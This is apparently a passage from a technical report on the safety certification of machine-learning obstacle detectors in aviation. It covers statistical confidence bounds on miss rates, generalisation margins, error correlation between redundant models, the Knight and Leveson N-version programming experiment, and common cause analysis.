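Let α be the risk of a wrong conclusion that the assessors are willing to accept, say 5%. If p were ln(1/α)/n or more, the right-hand side would be at most α, so a clean result would be that unlikely. The developers can therefore claim, with confidence 1 − α, that

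p < ln(1/α) / n

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound on the miss rate after n encounters without a miss is about 3/n. Demonstrating a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Demonstrating that the pair meets its requirement of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000, if the applicant tests the pair as a whole and assumes nothing about independence.

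The 95% describes the test procedure. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of being good enough. It means that a model that breaks the requirement would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. Good models can fail it too: one that misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has about a 26% chance of missing at least one in 3,000 encounters. A developer may prefer a longer test that tolerates a few misses:

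| Misses in the test | Encounters needed for 1 in 1,000 | Encounters needed for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 475,000 |
| 3 | 7,800 | 780,000 |

By an approximate calculation at 95% confidence, 3 misses in 8,000 encounters are just enough to support a requirement of 1 in 1,000, although the observed rate is about 1 in 2,700. The team has to fix the length of the test beforehand, because the stated confidence no longer holds if they keep testing until the result meets the requirement.

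Trying out several models on the same test set can also invalidate the guarantee unless the developers control it carefully, as Cima and colleagues warn. Suppose ten candidates each have a true miss rate of 1 obstacle in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. If their results were unrelated, the chance that at least one gets through would be 40%, and the team would naturally pick that one. EASA notes that changing the data or the training after a test may mean creating a new test set, which is a lot of work when each set holds 300,000 encounters.

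Real obstacles on runways are rare, so nearly all of the 300,000 encounters would have to be staged or simulated. For a catastrophic failure, where the limit is 1 in a billion per flight hour, the formula gives 3 billion flight hours without a failure, which is more than any test programme can supply.

### Margins for unseen data

The margin in MOC SA-01-8 comes from a somewhat different statistical tradition. A model's error on the data at hand is its *in-sample error*, and its expected error on new data is its *out-of-sample error*. The difference between the two is the *generalisation gap*, and a *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on that gap that holds with a stated probability, such as 99%. EASA expects applicants to quantify such bounds under Objective LM-04 and to check them against the test data under LM-14.

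Some bounds start from the training data and the complexity of the model. EASA gives one as an example:

gap < √( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

N is the number of training samples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a family of models is by how many different labellings of data it can fit. The bound tightens with more data and loosens with more flexibility. Delseny and colleagues use a simplified version to calculate that a deep network with a VC dimension of 100,000 needs about 10¹⁵ samples for a gap of at most 1 in 100,000. They call the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice.

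This requires far more data than the 300,000 encounters above, for two reasons. First, training searches a huge family of models for one that fits the training data, so the bound has to hold for every model in the family at once. A test set that played no part in training only has to support a statement about one finished model. Second, because of the square root, a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. With the zero-failure bound, a rate ten times smaller takes only ten times as much.

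EASA accepts that for large models such bounds are often too loose unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. In the meantime, it points to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large separate test set.

A research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was meant to provide a better answer. According to EASA (2024), a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years looking for concrete means of compliance, and generalisation guarantees were one of its three topics. The consortium tried promising methods on toy problems, then on complex aviation cases. The project's final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval*, carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Dalla Corte cites the project as finding that nearly all techniques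 for bounding the gap apply only narrowly, scale badly or give bounds that are too conservative. For a camera network, that leaves large, untouched test sets as the practical source of a margin.

Even with a test set, the choice of formula matters. Dalla Corte demands 99.99% confidence in the margin ε and suggests Hoeffding's inequality, which for n independent observations gives

P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

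For a failure with major consequences, he proposes that the exceedance rate on the test set be at most 5% minus a margin ε. A margin of one percentage point takes about 50,000 independent observations. With 2,000, the margin is nearly 5%, so only a model with no exceedances could pass. This method is workable for a requirement of a few per cent, but a margin of 1 in 100,000 would take about 50 billion observations, compared with roughly 920,000 for the zero-failure bound at the same confidence. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take into account that failures are rare, so it is unsuitable for requirements with very low failure rates.

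### From images to encounters to flight hours

The trials counted in all these formulas must be independent, but successive video images are not. If the network misses a grey crate in one image, it will probably miss it a tenth of a second later too.

Suppose a test covers 1,000 encounters with 10 images each, and the constituent raises an alert if the network detects the obstacle in any of the 10. The network misses the obstacle in 100 of the 10,000 images, or 1%. Anyone who treated the images as independent would calculate the probability of missing all ten as 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. The actual number of failures depends on where the 100 misses are:

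| Where the 100 missed images are | Encounters without an alert | Miss rate per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| One each in 100 encounters | 0 | none observed |
| Ten in one encounter, the rest scattered | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten each in 10 encounters | 10 | 1 in 100 |

The error rate per image is 1% in every row, so that rate alone can't show whether the model meets its requirement. The safe way to relate image errors to the requirement is to run the whole constituent, including the filter, on complete encounters and count those that end without an alert.

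If the model passes 3,000 encounters with 10 images each, the sample size is 3,000, not 30,000. It may be smaller still if the encounters are similar. Suppose a team films all 3,000 encounters on 30 days, with one crate and one kind of light per day. The encounters within a day are then close to repetitions. In the worst case there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 3/30, or 1 in 10.

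Dalla Corte also sketches how to convert an exceedance rate per prediction into a failure probability per flight hour, but the result can be misleading if errors are assumed to be independent. His system makes five predictions a second, or 18,000 an hour. If a single exceedance counts as a failure, a rate of 5% makes a failure practically certain every hour. If only ten exceedances in a row, lasting two seconds, are dangerous, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.05¹⁰ × 18,000, or about 2 in a billion per hour, which is close to the ceiling for catastrophic failures. But each prediction uses the last 60 sensor readings, so two successive predictions share 59 of them, and an error in one is very likely to carry over into the next. Dalla Corte lists correlation over time as a source of uncertainty, and presents the conversion only as a possible future development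 because it rests on strong assumptions such as independence.

It is unclear how Dalla Corte's proposed limits relate to the traditional ones. For the same misleading output, he requires hardware failures to stay below 1 in 100,000 but allows the network an exceedance rate of up to 5% minus the margin. He doesn't derive the 5% from the 1 in 100,000. He describes his limits as ambitious but reachable, and intends them to work with monitors, fallback functions and human oversight. They may be sensible targets for a developer, but satisfying them doesn't show that the system stays below a probability ceiling.

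To convert an error rate per encounter into a failure rate per hour, an applicant needs to know how often encounters happen. Delseny and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. In a city with one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it fails once in 1,000 hours, although the model and its test results are the same. So an estimate of the encounter rate is part of the safety evidence and needs its own margin.

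### When the test conditions differ from service

Suppose the runway model misses 0.05% of obstacles by day and 0.55% at dusk. If 10% of the test encounters are at dusk, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.55% = 0.1%

The measured error rate is 0.1%, exactly the maximum the requirement allows. But if the airline that buys the system makes 30% of its landings at dusk, the rate becomes 0.2%, twice the limit. A larger test set with the same mix of conditions would only confirm the 0.1% more precisely.

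Averages are a problem even when the mix is right, because a crew that lands at dusk faces the dusk rate. EASA cautions that the errors in these calculations are averages and that applicants should take this into account. Dalla Corte does so by dividing the ODD into bins and setting a separate, looser limit for the critical ones, on the argument that an aircraft spends little time in them. For major failures, this limit is 7.5%. He illustrates the method with invented figures for an image model:

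| Conditions | Images | Exceedance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day, visibility over 5 km | 3,333 | 0.3% |
| Night, over 5 km | 2,500 | 0.8% |
| Dusk, 1–5 km | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| Night, 1–5 km | 200 | 2.5% |
| Dusk, under 1 km | 155 | 3.1% |
| Night, under 1 km | 96 | 4.8% |

The average over all images is 0.8%, a sixth of the rate in the worst bin. The worst bin's rate of 4.8% is below the 7.5% limit, but the bin has only 96 images. With about 5 exceedances in 96 images, the true rate could be more than 10% at 95% confidence. Dalla Corte deliberately adds no margin for the bins. One of his reasons is that a small margin would require more images of rare conditions, and the dataset would then no longer reflect how often those conditions occur. The developers can avoid this problem by collecting as many foggy night images as they need, calculating the rate for each bin separately, and weighting the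 bins by their expected frequency to get an overall figure.

Binning doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought of. If the test set contains no runway with fresh snow at its edges, that condition has no bin and no measured error rate. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from data collected in service. Under Objective SA-03, EASA wants the applicant to define in advance the metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods that will show whether the design assumptions still hold. If dusk landings turn out to be 30% of all landings, the applicant can recalculate the overall miss rate from the rates already measured for each condition.

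### Do such probabilities belong in a safety analysis?

EASA expresses its own doubts in the footnote mentioned earlier, citing the DEEL group's discussion, which is blunter. Delseny and colleagues write that developers measure ML probabilities on a dataset and not in the real environment, so these probabilities can't serve as safety indicators as they stand. A detector may miss 1 pedestrian in a test with a million, but developers can use that figure only if they assume how close the test error is to the operational error. Delseny and colleagues know of no solution to this problem.

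They also object to how engineers interpret the numbers. A frequency makes sense for events that happen often enough to count, but the events that matter most in a safety analysis are very rare or have never happened. They argue that the probability of such an event is best understood as a degree of belief. It should be a tool for building an argument, and the analysis should state which interpretation it uses.

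The group objects to taking a test result at face value, not to using probabilities. It argues that current software standards don't fit ML because they deal only with systematic mistakes, and that a model's specification should include an acceptable error rate, as hardware specifications do.

Failure data for conventional components, like those for ML, are often too imprecise for accurate estimates. Existing guidance on large aeroplanes requires that this uncertainty be accounted for in a way that doesn't compromise safety. EASA takes the same cautious approach to ML, which partly addresses the problem: MOC SA-01-7 calls for a conservative estimate rather than an accurate one. Delseny and colleagues' description of classical safety assessments supports this approach. As far as they know, these assessments don't quantify the uncertainty of their own results. Engineers compensate by being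 deliberately pessimistic, limiting the analysis to foreseeable conditions, using several methods and revising the assessment after accidents.

A miss rate can be meaningful for a neural network even though software doesn't fail at random. Given the same image and a fixed order of calculation, the network will be wrong every time or never. But nobody can predict which images the camera will deliver, so the miss rate depends on both the model and the runways it will encounter. How well a measured rate predicts the rate in service therefore depends heavily on whether the test encounters resemble the real ones.

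The conservative bound accounts for the chance that 3,000 encounters happened to include none of the hard ones, but not for a test set with too few dusk landings or a simulator that renders wet concrete badly. Choosing 99% confidence instead of 95% doesn't address these errors, which can easily be larger than the one the bound controls. For a requirement of 1 in 1,000, a developer might plausibly collect enough realistic encounters and check the mix of conditions. At 1 in 100,000, the argument relies heavily on simulation, and at 1 in a billion the figure would rest almost entirely on assumptions.

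Delseny and colleagues base a practical rule on how the model's error level compares with the acceptable risk. If the model's errors are much rarer than the risk allows, only ordinary engineering mistakes matter and the existing standards apply. If the error level is close to the acceptable risk, the developers have to control both model errors and engineering mistakes and keep their combined risk within the acceptable level. If the model's errors are much more frequent than the risk allows, reducing engineering mistakes won't help, and the system needs a safeguard independent of the model. The runway detector is in this last group, since it misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the requirement allows 1 in 100,000.

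## Why does a second model help only if the two fail on different inputs?

In the runway example, the second model is meant to catch obstacles that the first misses. Its value depends on how often it misses those same obstacles.

### The joint failure rate

The definition of the error correlation ρ leads directly to the joint failure rate. If both items fail with the same probability p, solving the definition for the probability that both fail gives

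p_AB = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is the penalty for correlation, and when failures are rare it soon dominates, because p is so much larger than p². For the runway models, with p = 0.001:

| ρ | Both models miss | Compared with the requirement of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | ten times better |
| 0.009 | 1 in 100,000 | just meets it |
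| 0.01 | 1.1 in 100,000 | just fails it |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | ten times too many |
| 0.6 | 6 in 10,000 | sixty times too many |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | a hundred times too many |

A correlation of 0.01 here makes joint misses eleven times as frequent as they would be if the two models failed independently, although many fields would treat a correlation that small as zero. Researchers have measured correlations of about 0.6 between small image classifiers.

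Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the probability that the second model misses an obstacle the first has missed. This probability must be at most 1 in 100 to meet the requirement. The second model's miss rate on obstacles the first has missed can therefore be at most ten times its miss rate on obstacles in general.

The formula also implies that, however good the models are, a pair with ρ above zero can cut a single model's miss rate by at most a factor of 1/ρ, which is 100 when ρ = 0.01. If ρ stayed at 0.6, each model would have to miss no more than 1 obstacle in 60,000 for the pair to meet the requirement, and a model that good would almost meet it alone.

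Engineers of redundant hardware use a similar quantity, the β-factor, the probability that a failure in one channel comes from a common cause that also disables the others. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites hardware data in which β ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. For rare failures, β plays nearly the same role as ρ. Even a β of 0.07 would give the runway pair about 7 joint misses in 100,000, seven times the number allowed.

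When the two failure rates differ, ρ can be misleading. Suppose the second model misses 1 obstacle in 100, including every obstacle that the first one misses. The pair is then no better than the first model alone, but ρ is only about 0.31, because the second model also misses many obstacles that the first one detects. An applicant should therefore report the joint failure rate as well as the correlation.

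### How the decision rule changes the problem

So far, either model could raise the alert, which reduces misses but increases false alerts. If each model raises a false alert on 5 of every 1,000 approaches to a clear runway, the pair raises one on up to 10. Correlation lowers that number, to 5 if the false alerts always coincide.

If an alert requires both models to agree and their errors are independent, false alerts fall to 1 in 40,000 approaches, but missed obstacles rise to almost 2 in 1,000. Misses rise because a miss by either model suppresses the alert.

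Two-out-of-three voting is a compromise. The system alerts if at least two of three models detect an obstacle, so it misses the obstacle when two or more models do:

P(miss) = 3 · p₂ − 2t

Here p₂ is the joint miss rate of each pair and t is the rate at which all three models miss. The formula subtracts 2t because a triple miss appears in all three pairs and should count only once. With independent errors, the voter misses about 3 obstacles in a million and raises a false alert on about 1 in 13,000 approaches. But it tolerates less correlation than the either-model rule, because it misses an obstacle whenever both models in any of the three pairs miss it. If ρ is 0.01 for every pair, the voter misses between 1.1 and 3.3 obstacles in 100,000, depending on t. An applicant who doesn't know t would need to show that ρ is at most about 0.0023 for every pair.

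A comparator checks whether two outputs agree and, if they don't, puts the system into a safe state instead of choosing between them. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. In the Airbus A310, two different programs calculated the commands for the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by more than a threshold for longer than a set time. The crew could then fly and land safely with backup procedures. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

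A comparator misses an error only when both models give matching wrong answers. If the output is an alert that is either on or off, two models that both miss an obstacle always match. With a numerical output, such as the distance to the obstacle, the comparator can detect an error even when both models are wrong. If fog makes both estimates wrong in random directions, they will often differ enough for the comparator to detect the error, but it won't detect it if both models overestimate the distance by a similar amount.

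A comparator also needs a safe state to switch to. Stopping is safe for a train but isn't possible for an aircraft in flight. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, therefore count detected failures as failures too, conservatively assuming that nothing else can take over a critical function.

### Three models can be independent in pairs and still fail together

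Suppose the aircraft carries three runway models and an alert from any one of them is enough. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle only once in a billion encounters. Showing that the misses of every pair of models have zero correlation doesn't establish that rate.

If all three models miss the obstacle together in one of every million encounters, and their other misses never overlap, then each pair also misses together once in a million encounters. This equals the product of their individual miss rates, 0.001 × 0.001, so the misses of every pair are independent, with ρ = 0. But the three-model system also fails once in a million encounters, a thousand times more often than the engineers would calculate. The third model adds nothing because it misses whenever the other two do.

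A majority voter does slightly better under this pattern than under full independence. By the formula above, it misses 3 − 2 = 1 obstacle in a million, compared with about 3 under full independence. Evidence about pairs is enough to bound the failure rate of a two-out-of-three system, but a system that needs only one working item out of three requires evidence about all three at once.

Eckhardt and Lee criticise an earlier reliability model, which included a correlation factor, for calculating the probability that three or more programs fail together from the probabilities for pairs. They also doubt that a single number can describe the dependence between failures, since some inputs are much more likely than others to make several programs fail.

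### Why independent development doesn't give independent errors

Eckhardt and Lee studied *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. They showed that the programs don't necessarily fail independently, even if the teams are completely independent. Supporters of the method had hoped that keeping the teams from talking to each other would be enough.

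Their argument starts from all the programs that teams could write to a given specification. Let θ(x), the *difficulty* of input x, be the share of these programs that fail on it. If two programs come from this population independently, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². So for any one input the failures are independent. In operation, however, the inputs vary, and the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all of them. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

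p_AB = p² + Var(θ)

Comparing this with the first formula shows that ρ · p(1 − p) equals the variance of the difficulty. On average over the population, failures are therefore correlated whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the teams share no code, data or misunderstandings.

The grey crate at dusk, from the beginning of the report, is the 1% row of the next table. In every row, a single model misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and θ is zero outside the difficult encounters, but the misses are increasingly concentrated:

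| Share of encounters that are difficult | θ in those encounters | Both models miss | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

Littlewood explains the effect with two identical pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of this type, so the other is more likely than usual to fail too. In the 1% row, a miss by the first runway model shows that the encounter is difficult, and in difficult encounters the second model misses 1 obstacle in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

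Additional models also help less for the same reason. If any one alert is enough, a third model in the 1% row reduces joint misses by a factor of 10, to 1 in 100,000, whereas it would reduce them by a factor of 1,000 if the models failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this affects majority voting. In a hypothetical example they considered reasonable, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Majority voting among five programs reduces failures by a factor of about 100. If the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below 1 failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with 5 under independence.

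Majority voting makes a wrong answer more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a single program chosen at random has a 60% chance of getting it wrong. The chance rises to 65% for a majority vote of three programs and 68% for a vote of five.

These results are averages over pairs of programs, and a particular pair can do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two given programs might never fail on the same input. An applicant has to certify one particular pair, and these averages don't give the correlation between its failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that developers have to measure the combined system.

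Littlewood and colleagues also think it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ(x) for conventional software, since this would take many separately written programs. It is easier to estimate for neural networks, because a developer can train the same network a hundred times from different random starting weights and count how many versions miss each obstacle. The estimate applies only to that training process and the obstacles tested, but the developer can use it to identify difficult encounters before choosing a second model.

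### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Difficulty depends on how people solve a problem as well as on the problem itself. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model by letting programs come from different development methods. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

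p_AB = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for A tend to be difficult for B too. If A's difficult inputs tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose one runway model uses an ordinary camera and has trouble with 1% of encounters, mostly at dusk. The other uses a thermal camera and has trouble with 1% too, mostly when the obstacle is as warm as the runway. Each misses a tenth of the obstacles in its own difficult encounters, and the misses are unrelated within any one encounter. The joint miss rate then depends on the overlap:

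- If the same encounters are difficult for both models, they miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 together.
- If a tenth of each model's difficult encounters are difficult for the other, they miss 1 in 100,000, which just meets the requirement.
- If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the overlap is 1% of 1% and they miss 1 in a million.
- If there is no overlap, they never miss the same obstacle.

Nearly all of the benefit comes from removing positive covariance between the two models' failures. When failures are this rare, going from independent failures to no joint failures changes the correlation ρ only from 0 to about −0.001.

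Using two methods doesn't guarantee an improvement. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of a pair from method A and a pair from method B, but it can fail together more often than the better of the two. If method B is worse than A on every input, replacing one of two A models with a B model makes joint failures more likely. For two-out-of-three systems, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice.

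Littlewood and colleagues cite the Airbus A320's flight control software as an industrial example of deliberately different development methods. Boeing decided against different software versions for its 777 because they would have required limiting communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps the engineers find mistakes in the requirements, which would otherwise affect every version.

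### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program for a simple missile-defence problem from an aerospace company. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students received the same specification, worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

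This produced 27 Pascal programs, 9 from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Each student had 15 sample cases for debugging, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that the testing wouldn't filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

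The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. The average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, and the worst failed in 9,656. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

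They also published the number of shared failures for every pair of programs from different universities. The pairs varied enormously, as a few examples show (the last three columns follow from the published counts):

| Programs | Failures of each | Shared failures | Expected if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 71 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
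| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22 | 0.006 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11 | 0.001 |

Program 20 failed in every case where program 8 did, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8, even though the students who wrote them studied at opposite ends of the country. Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently, although program 22 was the least reliable program. The development process was the same for every student, so nobody could have used it to predict which programs would fail together.

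Redundancy was still worthwhile on average. The published counts allow a comparison of average failures per million cases:

| System | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, at least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |

A second program thus prevented about 98% of a single program's failures. But the programs failed together more than 30 times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-program systems were also considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

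The causes fit the idea that some inputs are difficult. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, and about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student considered only an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

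However, programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Each failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

### The objections and the reply

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

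The critics mainly claimed that better-run experiments at UCLA had produced different results. In one of them, the teams removed 82 faults before accepting six programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted identical faults and hadn't tested whether failures coincided. In their own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had often caused failures on the same input. They also cited a larger NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. One of the critics had worked on that experiment, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

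The critics also considered the programs poor and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, lower than any the UCLA group had published, so the first criticism is hard to maintain. Knight and Leveson explained that the students had already tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coinciding failures. If programmers tend to overlook a certain case, the people who write the tests may well overlook it too.

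The objection about voting has some merit. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a redundant system gives a wrong result only if its versions make *similar* errors at the same time, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed. They replied that a system that produces no agreed answer has also failed to do its job. Their reply is right for a function that must continue, but too strict for one that can stop safely, such as the railway signals that turn red. The difference in counting did not matter in this experiment, because voting on each output separately gave the same results.

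Critics also complained that a six-page specification and programs of a few hundred lines left little room for diversity. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, but Knight and Leveson answered that it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less freedom to differ. They added that both problems were tiny by industrial standards.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that using students was a weakness of all the university experiments. But they noted that one of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program still failed on some of the same inputs as the program of a student who had none. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version prevented about 70% of the first version's failures. That gain was useful, but it doesn't show that professionals make independent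 errors.

The reply successfully defends the narrow conclusion that independence did not hold for these programs. It doesn't show how large the correlation would be for another problem or a better development process, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that it did. They argued that anyone who expects a better process to reduce coinciding failures should demonstrate it in a controlled experiment, and they knew of no experiment that had done so. The cost of writing many versions has long hindered such work. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people have begun generating many programs from one specification.

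Cheap versions won't be enough for the most critical functions. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates these functions require. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

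## Which shared causes can make redundant models fail together?

Developers can't assume that two models fail independently, so they have to look for what could make the models fail together. Redundant models usually have a lot in common. They may view the same scene, learn from the same images and run on the same type of chip. Aviation has an established method for finding such links, called *common cause analysis*.

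### How aviation looks for common causes

Common cause analysis has three parts. Particular risk analysis covers events that can damage several items at once, such as a burst tyre or a bird strike. Zonal analysis covers items installed close together, where one leaking pipe could disable both. Zonal analysis is needed because safety engineers mostly work from schematics. *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) points out that schematics don't sufficiently cover the physical installation. The third part, common mode analysis, matters most for models because it includes mistakes in requirements, design and implementation that can affect several items.

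The current method for common mode analysis is in Appendix M of ARP4761A, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-135. Engineers first list the places where the safety assessment relies on two items not failing together. In the runway example, the only such place is the assumption that the two models miss obstacles independently. The engineers then adapt a general questionnaire about possible common causes to their project. For each element the items share, they ask whether one defect or condition could make both fail. If so, they remove the shared element, separate the items from its effects, or justify keeping it.

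The standard gives little detail on how to do this for development mistakes. Experts from the Brazilian, European, American and Canadian authorities worked on the problem from 2022 to 2025. Their report, the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, recommends a separate, more detailed assessment for catastrophic failures. It includes an invented flap system with a command lane, which drives the flap motor, and a monitor lane, which checks it. Three entries in the example end differently:

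- The processor in the monitor lane helps release the flap brake and also detects flaps that don't respond. One design mistake in this processor could leave the flaps stuck without any warning to the crew. The analysis had listed this as two errors that would have to coincide, but it is really one, so the engineers must change the design.
- Both lanes use identical input/output chips, and one mistake in the chip's design could corrupt the flap position that both lanes report. The engineers accept this because a checksum reveals the corruption and the flight controls then use a safe default value.
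- Both lanes rely on the same type of position sensor on the flap lever. The engineers accept this too, because the sensor is simple enough to analyse and test completely.

The second and third solutions are hard to apply to the runway models. A checksum can reveal that the message "no obstacle" changed on its way to the cockpit, but not that it was wrong from the start. Nobody can test a neural network on every possible image. The Certification Management Team sometimes accepts long service history as a justification, but engineers must show that the earlier applications and operating environments were similar. Years of use in phone apps would be little evidence of how a network behaves on runways at dusk. So a developer who finds a serious common cause will usually have to change the design.

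An analysis of shared causes can also be too coarse or too detailed. Engineers who treat "the neural network" as a single element may overlook that both networks started from the same weights, while those who examine every layer separately may miss how the layers interact. The Certification Management Team warns of both extremes in the analysis of flight controls.

The assessment produces a reasoned list rather than a correlation. The authorities want engineers to include development mistakes in fault trees without assigning probabilities to them, and to describe in words what each safeguard covers. They call the assessment "inherently subjective". It applies only to catastrophic failures on large aeroplanes, and EASA doesn't yet accept machine learning at the assurance level that such failures require, so for now an applicant with redundant models would be using the method outside its intended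 scope.

In the automotive standard ISO 26262, *dependent failure analysis* covers both common causes and cascading failures, in which one item's failure makes another fail. For example, one model might crash and block a data connection that the other needs. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) require engineers to analyse both kinds of failure between a learned component and its monitor and to remove the underlying causes. However, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ISO 26262 is about malfunctions. A separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers the performance limits of sensors and algorithms, such as a network that works as built but can't see a grey crate. A car maker who looks for dependent failures only among malfunctions could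 therefore overlook shared performance limits, which are one of the most likely reasons for two detectors to fail together.

### What the two runway models may share

The next table follows the runway models from input to output and ends with the requirement behind both. The failures are invented but plausible:

| Shared element | How it could make both models fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
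| Weather and scene | A grey crate on wet concrete at dusk has almost no contrast | A second kind of sensor, or a narrower ODD |
| Camera | Dirt on the lens hides part of the runway | Two cameras in different places |
| Pre-processing | The code crops away the far end of the runway | Separately written code |
| Training images | No image shows a runway with fresh snow at its edges | Separate collections from different airports and seasons |
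| Labels and labelling rules | Annotators skipped small objects, so both models treat them as background | A second team with its own rules |
| Pre-trained weights | Both networks inherit a reliance on surface texture and miss smooth objects | Different starting networks |
| Architecture | Both networks shrink the image until a distant deer disappears | A second architecture that keeps more detail |
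| Training software | A bug mirrors images but not their labels, so both models learn wrong positions | Different training software |
| Conversion tool | Rounding removes the faint contrasts in night images | Different tools, and a check of each converted model |
| Processor | A design fault in the chip gives wrong results for one operation | Different types of processor |
| Power | A voltage drop restarts both computers during the approach | Separate supplies |
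| Written requirement | It mentions only vehicles and animals, so neither team trains its model to detect a lost wheel | A second model with a different function |

Aviation has long experience with cameras, processors and power supplies. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, the FAA asks applicants to pay special attention to design techniques that stop a single event from harming more than one redundant channel. There is much less experience with the elements that come from training.

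Pre-trained weights are a shared cause that is easy to overlook. Developers often start with a network already trained on millions of general photographs, because they then need fewer runway images to finish training it. Two teams working separately may download the same network.

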